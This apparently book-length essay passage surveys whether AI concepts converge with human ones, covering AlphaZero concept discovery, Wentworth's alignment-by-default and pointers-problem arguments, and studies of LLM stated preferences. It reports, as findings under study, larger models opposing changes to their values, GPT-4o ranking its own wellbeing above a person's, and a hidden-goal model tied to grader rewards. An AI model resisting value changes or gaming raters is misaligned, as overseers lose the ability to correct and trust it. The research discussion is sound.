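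A probe that guesses would score 50% if half of the test positions contain a concept. Compared with that baseline, human concepts do become much harder to read in the deeper layers. But those layers have to choose a move, and they may drop information that is no longer needed, such as the presence of a knight outpost once the network has used it to pick the move. To show that the network has an alien concept, researchers would need positive evidence of what replaced the human one.

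### Extracting a concept without a label

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that has no name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's choices in place of labels. Its search explores several lines of play from a position and selects one. Differences between the network's activations along that line and along a worse one may reflect the reason for the choice.

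Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those at the same step of the worse line. In outline, the method looks for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^- + 1 \ \text{ for every } t$$

$\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it tends to set most entries to zero, so the result uses few activations. The 1 is a margin that rules out the useless answer $v = 0$. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is the best solution overall.

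Suppose there are three activations and two steps, and the differences $z_t^+ - z_t^-$ are $(2, 0, -1)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$. The solution is $v = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.2)$, and its dot product with each difference is 1. The second activation never differs between the lines, so it gets no weight.

If the network has enough activations, any pair of lines will produce some vector, but most of these vectors will be worthless. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only those that passed two tests.

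The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected positions that strongly express the concept, called prototypes, and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the stronger version's moves on them. They then checked whether this student chose the stronger version's moves more often on prototypes it had not seen in training. If it did, the prototypes shared something that a learner could apply to new positions. If the student improved only on the training examples, the researchers discarded the concept.

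This test is easier to pass because the student and teacher are versions of the same model. Subliminal learning shows that a trait can pass between copies of one model through data from which a different model learns little. A concept that an older version of AlphaZero can learn from a newer one might be harder to teach to an unrelated network or a person.

The second test was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from human games and on positions from its own games, and found the main directions in which its activations varied in each set. They then measured how well each set of directions could rebuild the concept vector. If $u_i^H$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^A$ those from AlphaZero's games, the comparison for the top $k$ directions is

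$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i\le k}\beta_i u_i^H\Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i\le k}\gamma_i u_i^A\Big\rVert^2$$

A positive difference means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. For example, if the human directions leave an error of 0.40 and AlphaZero's leave 0.15, the difference is 0.25.

This filter is reasonable but indirect. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the test compares the positions that arise in human and AlphaZero games, not the players' thoughts. A plan that every grandmaster understands but considers too risky would rarely appear in human games, so the test could count it as novel.

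### Teaching four grandmasters

The strongest evidence comes from Schut and colleagues' experiment with four top grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. The players first tried to find the best move in a set of prototype positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions. Finally, they tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four solved more positions after studying than before.

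Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this to show that the concepts were alien but learnable, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players could have improved by learning AlphaZero's general style of play, such as giving up material for long-term pressure, without grasping any particular concept. They could also have improved through practice with the format, or because the last set of positions happened to be easier.

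A control group that studied AlphaZero's choices in unrelated positions would have distinguished between these explanations, but Schut and colleagues describe no such group. Chance could also explain the improvement, because there were only four players. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved one time in 16.

A journal version, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. Even if the players learned only a general taste, the result shows that world-class experts could learn something useful from a network that had never seen a human game. It provides less evidence about concepts that are too complicated for people to learn, since the teachability test and the choice of examples both favour concepts that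 can be taught.

### The case for new words

A concept that a grandmaster can learn from examples still has no name, which makes it hard to discuss or ask for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent words for such concepts. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, with some concepts belonging only to machines and others only to humans. They expect even the apparently shared concepts to differ on close inspection.

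A possible example is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts. AlphaGo may have been responding to a general pattern that human players had not noticed, but nobody has yet identified it.

The argument for new words has three main parts. A word sets a useful level of detail, because it has to apply often enough to be worth having but not so often that it means nothing. Unlike a paragraph of explanation, a word can also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat". And a new word may protect researchers from their own expectations. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.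 The same worry applies to labels for autoencoder features, since the person or language model choosing them has only existing words to use.

One objection is that people can describe anything with existing words, given enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept this but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to use. That supports the claim that new words would be convenient, but not the stronger claim in their title. They also acknowledge that people can name something without understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can acquire what lies just beyond their current ability if they have help. People would not understand a concept far beyond that, even if it had a name.

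### Three invented words

Hewitt and colleagues tried out the idea on Gemma. They added a new token to its vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding, its starting vector. The training data consisted of prompts $x$ containing the new word, each with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

$E_w$ is the new embedding, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a preference-training loss. All other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word. The new word can therefore only elicit abilities the model already has.

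The first word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On the test instructions, the original Gemma's answers were too short and never met either of two length requirements. Many more answers met them with the new word, which may partly mean "write more".

The second word stood for diversity. To test it, the researchers asked Gemma to repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. A player who guesses at random finds a given number within ten tries with probability $1-(8/9)^{10}$, or 69%. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even after 100 tries. This is close to 2/9, the highest possible chance for a player who guesses only two of the nine numbers. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

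Unlike the first two words, which carry human concepts to the model, the third carries a concept from the model to humans. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them. The researchers then trained the word on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, and the word came to reflect that.

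The refusal is a small discovery about the model, but the effect on scores was modest. Gemma gave the "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. Humans also already have this concept, since anyone can understand "effusive and not a refusal". The experiment shows how researchers could attach a word to a superhuman concept if they had pairs of answers that differed in it. Such pairs are much harder to find in open-ended writing than in chess, where search identifies the better line.

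### Does size bring models closer to human judgement?

Hewitt and colleagues also consider the view that scaling will close the gap without new words, since larger models keep getting better at human tasks. They predict instead that the gap, which may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, will widen again as models surpass them. Chess gives this prediction only limited support. There is more direct evidence on the narrower question of whether larger models agree more with people about which things are alike.

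Older results from image recognition mostly suggest that larger or more accurate models don't agree more with human similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues review studies in which models that recognised objects better often agreed *less* with people. A separate 2023 study, also led by Muttenthaler, found that model size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement, while the training data and objective mattered much more. A learned linear transformation could remove much of the difference, so the models seem to contain much of the information behind human judgements but weight it differently.

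E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested newer models, which accept both images and text. They used the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. Earlier researchers had fitted 4.7 million human choices with 66 dimensions, such as "metallic". If $w_i$ lists object $i$'s values on these dimensions, the probability that people find $i$ and $j$ the most similar pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

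$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot w_j}}{e^{w_i\cdot w_j}+e^{w_i\cdot w_k}+e^{w_j\cdot w_k}}$$

The table shows how often three sizes of Qwen3-VL matched the human choice. Guessing would score 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, the highest realistic score is about 68.7%.

| Parameters (billions) | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning first | After training on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
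| 4 | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

When the models answered immediately, agreement fell as size increased. When they reasoned first, the largest did best, but the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest. E and colleagues attribute the gain to conceptual structures that emerge in stronger models. A two-point difference among three models is weak evidence for that. The largest model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it differs from the others in more than size.

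Telling a model which dimension mattered most to people did not help either. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this hint lowered agreement from 53.4% to 49.0%. The model could presumably understand the word "metallic", but it still did not compare objects as people do. Training on the human choices, along with written explanations based on the 66 dimensions, brought all three sizes to about the same level, so here too the training data made more difference than size.

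Generative models give a more positive result. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 25 open image and video generators on pairs of pictures. In some pairs, one picture showed a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down. In others, shadows, reflections or the direction of the light had become inconsistent. Most image generators learn by removing noise from pictures, so a picture that fits what they have learned should give a lower error. For each pair, Fukiage compared the rise in error,

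$$u = L_{\text{modified}} - L_{\text{original}},$$

with the fall in how natural people rated the picture. The median correlation between the two was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for lighting, and the best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. People notice altered features much less when the whole face is upside down, and the models' errors showed the same pattern.

Agreement with people generally rose with model size in both tasks. The clearest example is JiT, a family of image generators trained only on ImageNet photographs, whose agreement with people on faces rose steadily with size to 0.58. But for reflections, larger models responded more strongly to the inconsistencies without agreeing any better with people about which ones looked unnatural. A slightly wrong colour in a reflection also bothered people much more than it affected the models. A larger model can therefore detect more of the faults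 in a picture and still rank them differently from a person.

These results aren't directly comparable, because Fukiage measured prediction errors, E and colleagues measured choices, and the older studies mostly compared internal representations. Most of the models differ in training data as well as size. Together, the results suggest that making models larger brings them closer to human judgement on some tasks but not on others.

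### Learning well without human concepts

A model can learn well without agreeing with people about which images are similar. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements. Models with either high or low agreement with people learned new categories from a few examples better than models in the middle, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy on the original task.

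Their explanation treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the car?" A student with different representations will interpret some answers wrongly. If the two disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of such questions, each answer carries at most

$$C = 1 + \epsilon\log_2\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.53 bits, so the student needs about twice as many answers as one who agrees perfectly. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ it is 0.12, and at 0.5 it is zero. Beyond that it rises again, because a student who knows that most answers come out reversed can flip them.

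This explains why agreement helps, but it is less convincing for the models that agree least with people. To disagree on nine questions out of ten, a model must nearly reverse human judgement. A model with its own unrelated concepts would disagree on about half, which is the worst case in the theory. The models that agree least may learn well for a different reason, such as having a set of distinctions that suits the task. The experiment still shows that models can perform well without human-like representations. Models closer to human judgement also coped better with unusual images, which is a practical reason to want them.

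### Agreement between models but not with people

Similarity between models and similarity to people are separate measurements, and two models can agree with each other perfectly while often disagreeing with people. Suppose each model agrees with people on 60% of yes-or-no questions about which objects are closer. If both differ from people on the same 40%, they agree with each other on every question. If they differ from people on entirely separate questions, they agree with each other on only 20%. Closer agreement with people narrows this range, so two models that each agree with people 95% of the time must agree with each other at least 90% of the time.

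More tasks, more capacity and a preference for simple solutions might make models converge, but they favour whatever works best for the data and the objective, whether or not people have a concept for it. Human concepts also have to suit human memory and conversation. A chess player can follow only a few lines at once, so the ideas in chess books have to be useful to someone with that limit. A network that evaluates thousands of positions doesn't have that limit.

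Pretraining on human text works against this kind of drift in language models, because predicting what people write requires the distinctions that people make. Training that rewards only a checkable result, such as a won game or a correct proof, has no comparable pull towards human concepts.

AlphaZero offers some evidence of convergence without human data. When McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second training run, human concepts developed in a remarkably similar way. AlphaZero's play developed in an order that differed in notable respects from the history of human chess. But the probes in both runs tested for concepts that people already have, so they can't show whether the two runs also shared concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues' teachability test could check this if the student were a separately trained chess network instead of an earlier AlphaZero.

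## Is the shared concept the intended one?

Models that agree with each other can still differ from people, so convergence helps safety training only if the concept that models share is also the one the trainers mean. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, sets out a hopeful argument that it might be in *Alignment By Default*:

1. The world has natural categories, such as trees.
2. Capable learners find these categories, because they need them to predict well with limited memory.
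3. Human values refer to such categories, so a network trained only to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values.
4. A modest amount of training on human feedback then attaches the model's behaviour to that representation, because using it is an easy way to score well.

Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that prediction alone produces the simple representation and, if it does, a 10–20% chance that the last step works. The product is 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He thought the argument would probably fail, but that it might do better than some much more elaborate proposals.

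### Natural categories

You can tell how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it or from the parts it drives. The jiggling of one atom in the gear tells you almost nothing about anything else, because noise soon drowns out its effects. Wentworth calls a summary natural if it captures the information that matters far away and doesn't depend much on what counts as far.

One theorem behind this idea concerns a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to \dots$ in which each stage depends only on the one before, as in a game of whispers. The information that stage $n$ holds about stage 1 never increases with $n$ and can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far enough along the chain, each step loses almost no information about stage 1.

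Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, formalise the proof but doubt that it shows as much as Wentworth suggests. The theorem describes the information that survives at unlimited distance. A gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy, so in the limit it disappears along with the motion of individual atoms. No theorem shows that natural categories are distinct from each other either, so a learner might track the gear's speed and temperature separately or track some blend of the two.

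What counts as natural can also depend on how someone describes the system. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, each with its own random jitter. Either position shows which side the pair is on, so that fact appears twice and Wentworth's definition picks it out. Physicists use this description, but they also describe such pairs by their centre and the gap between the particles. In that description, only the centre shows which side the pair is on, so the fact appears once and no longer qualifies.

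Lang and colleagues still find substantial evidence for many of Wentworth's claims in intuition and examples, but not in the theorems. That seems right, since the best reason to think "tree" is a natural category is that people and neural networks have both arrived at it.

### Whether learners find the same categories

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations for one mathematical task. Image and language models also agree much more on coarse groupings than on fine ones.

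Even perfect agreement about information wouldn't be enough for the hopeful argument. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody without the key can use it. Wentworth makes a similar point with a simulation of every molecule in a human body. It contains all the information about that person's values, but nothing in it identifies which part represents them. The fourth premise needs a representation simple enough for a little training to attach to. Wentworth's evidence that networks form such representations comes from concepts like "tree", which some image networks represent with a single neuron or direction.

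If the second premise holds, general learners should also be able to learn each other's concepts, so a model's ideas should not be fundamentally alien to people. Lang and colleagues add the exception that a larger system may track things in more detail than people can follow, so some of its concepts could be superhuman.

### The pointers problem

People care about friends, forests and the happiness of strangers, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They infer these things from what they sense, which makes them latent variables in each person's model of the world. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* treats a person as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

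$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(Z)\mid a\big]$$

where $Z$ stands for the latent variables in her model and $u$ is how much she values them. The difficulty is that $Z$ belongs to her model. An AI that wants to increase $u$ has to work out what $Z$ corresponds to in the world, or in its own very different model.

Sometimes the variable a person cares about corresponds to nothing real. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and nothing in the world could make that true or false. Other variables are real, but the person can only estimate them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in its news coverage, so the AI concludes that they prefer genocides to go unreported. It has learned what affects people's estimate of a world's value $u$, instead of what affects $u$ itself.

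Behaviour can't reveal everything people value, because they also care about things their choices never affect. An AI sees a limited sample of what people value and has to predict the rest, which De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

An AI could avoid some of these problems by adopting the person's model of the world, but then it would adopt her mistakes too. If it uses a better model, some of her terms may no longer mean anything. A medieval farmer's views on genetic engineering, for example, would depend heavily on how someone explained it to him.

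There are good replies for many ordinary concepts. Even an alien would probably notice trees, since examining one tree reveals a lot about others. Wentworth has since separated two claims that the original argument combined. He is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural categories, but much less confident that human values themselves are. This weakens the third premise considerably, because a model could have excellent concepts of "person" and "forest" but no simple representation of how much each matters.

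Language models also have an advantage over the AI in Wentworth's example, because they learn from human writing. To predict ghost stories, a model has to represent ghosts roughly as people imagine them. So the model may well contain the human idea of a ghost even if nothing in the world matches it. But it would still be unclear what the model should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

### What is good and what people approve of

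The fourth premise faces a more direct problem. Emergent misalignment suggests that training can attach behaviour to a concept the trainers never mentioned. With human feedback, that concept could be "what a human would approve of" instead of "what is good". The feedback records approval, so the first concept fits it at least as well as the second.

Wentworth hopes that feedback is too crude for training to distinguish "good" from "what raters approve of". Suppose trainers collect 10,000 judgements and the raters are wrong about 1% of them. If the mistakes are random, neither concept predicts them and both fit equally well. But if the raters consistently approve of confident wrong answers, the approval concept fits every judgement, while "good" fails to fit 100 of them.

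How much this matters depends on the number of judgements. For a learner that seeks the shortest description of its data, listing errors at a rate of 1% takes about 0.08 bits per judgement:

| Judgements | Cost of listing the errors of "good" |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8 bits |
| 1,000 | 81 bits |
| 10,000 | 808 bits |

If "what raters approve of" takes 50 bits more to specify than "good", the learner will prefer "good" until it has about 620 judgements, and approval after that. Wentworth describes this as a window in which the data is good enough to point to human values, but not so good that the model learns how the trainers collected it. He says the window may not exist. In this example, it doesn't exist if the two concepts are equally easy to specify, because then a single consistent mistake makes the learner prefer approval.

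"Good" and "what raters reward" could well be equally easy starting points for a model. Human writing is full of flattery, advertising and reviews, and predicting it requires a good idea of what people like. The behaviour of Anthropic's model with a hidden goal did become tied to what graders reward, though only after deliberate training. But the habits of one company's raters are obscure compared with right and wrong, so "good" might be the easier starting point.

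Trainers can also collect data that separates the two concepts. For example, they could find software that reviewers approved but that later failed, and label it as bad. Each such example is evidence that the intended concept isn't reviewer approval. But this works only where someone eventually discovers the mistake, and raters who share a blind spot won't discover it.

Trial and error doesn't escape the problem either, because developers who try many training methods and keep the models that seem to behave well are selecting for the appearance of good behavior. Wentworth considers this the most likely way for his scenario to fail, and he notes that nothing in the scenario would detect the failure. If it did succeed, the model would be using a basically correct concept of human values instead of an approximation, so it could help design its successors without errors growing from one generation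 to the next.

### Choosing the highest-scoring output

A nearly correct concept may be good enough for some uses and useless for others. Suppose a model considers 10,000 possible outputs and approves 1,000 of them, 10 of which are bad. Someone who picks an approved output at random gets a bad one 1% of the time. But suppose the model also scores the outputs and someone always picks the highest-scoring one. If the 10 bad outputs score highest, that pick is always bad, even though the concept is equally accurate.

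The change is gradual. Someone could draw several approved outputs at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the one with the highest score:

| Outputs drawn | Chance that the one kept is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

This is the worst case. If the bad outputs were spread evenly over the scores, picking the highest-scoring output would be no riskier than picking at random. Selection can even help when the scores contain errors. Suppose an output's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance. An output with a score of $s$ then has an expected true value of $s/2$, so outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

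Optimising a score goes wrong when something other than real quality can raise it much further than quality can. For example, a dishonest medical answer can be more reassuring than an honest one because it can promise a cure that doesn't exist. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses the term "siren worlds" for options that look good to people but aren't. It also says that an approximate measure of value is almost never good enough to optimise, which is too strong if errors behave as in the normal case. How often real models' errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring options is an empirical question.

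Convergence could make the worst case harder to catch, because a second model with the same concept would give the same 10 bad outputs the same high scores. High average agreement between models, or between a model and people, is weak evidence about the few outputs that strong selection picks out.

### Whether models' stated preferences converge

Researchers can also ask models directly what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, then gave every outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, chosen so that the model's probability of picking $x$ over $y$ comes as close as possible to

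$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ again the normal distribution function. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

This formula fitted more capable models better. Their preferences also formed cycles less often (A over B, B over C, C over A), in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and suspect that the models converge because their pretraining data overlaps.

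Some of the convergence could come from reduced noise. Suppose two models have the same underlying utilities, but each is measured with independent noise. The cosine between the two measured lists will be about 0.5 if the noise is as large as the utilities, and 0.8 if it is half as large. More capable models answered more consistently, so their lists would look more alike even if no model's values had changed.

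If the convergence is real, it isn't reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Presumably no trainer intended either preference. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, but more averse to gaining power by force.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are this coherent. They rewrote 100 of the outcomes at seven strengths, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A improves. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed this test. Nor did the pass rate rise steadily with size:

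| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure even when the sequence rises overall, as most did. It can also be too easy, since a model passes if it always chooses the fixed alternative, because its rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices changed very little as the outcomes improved. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

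*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead, asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but for none of them when it had no task.

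So the broad order of preferences seems stable, but the comparisons that matter most for safety depend on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama-3.1-8B the least, which makes it hard to argue that preferences become more fixed as models become more capable.

There is also a gap between models' statements and their behavior. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a measure of the difference between a model's stated principle and the one that explains its choices in specific situations. Mazeika and colleagues did find some connection between statements and behavior, with the largest models choosing the highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions.

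A newer study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), compares models' answers with human responses to the World Values Survey and reports that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised set of values. We would expect this result whether training had taught the models good values or had taught them which values people approve of.
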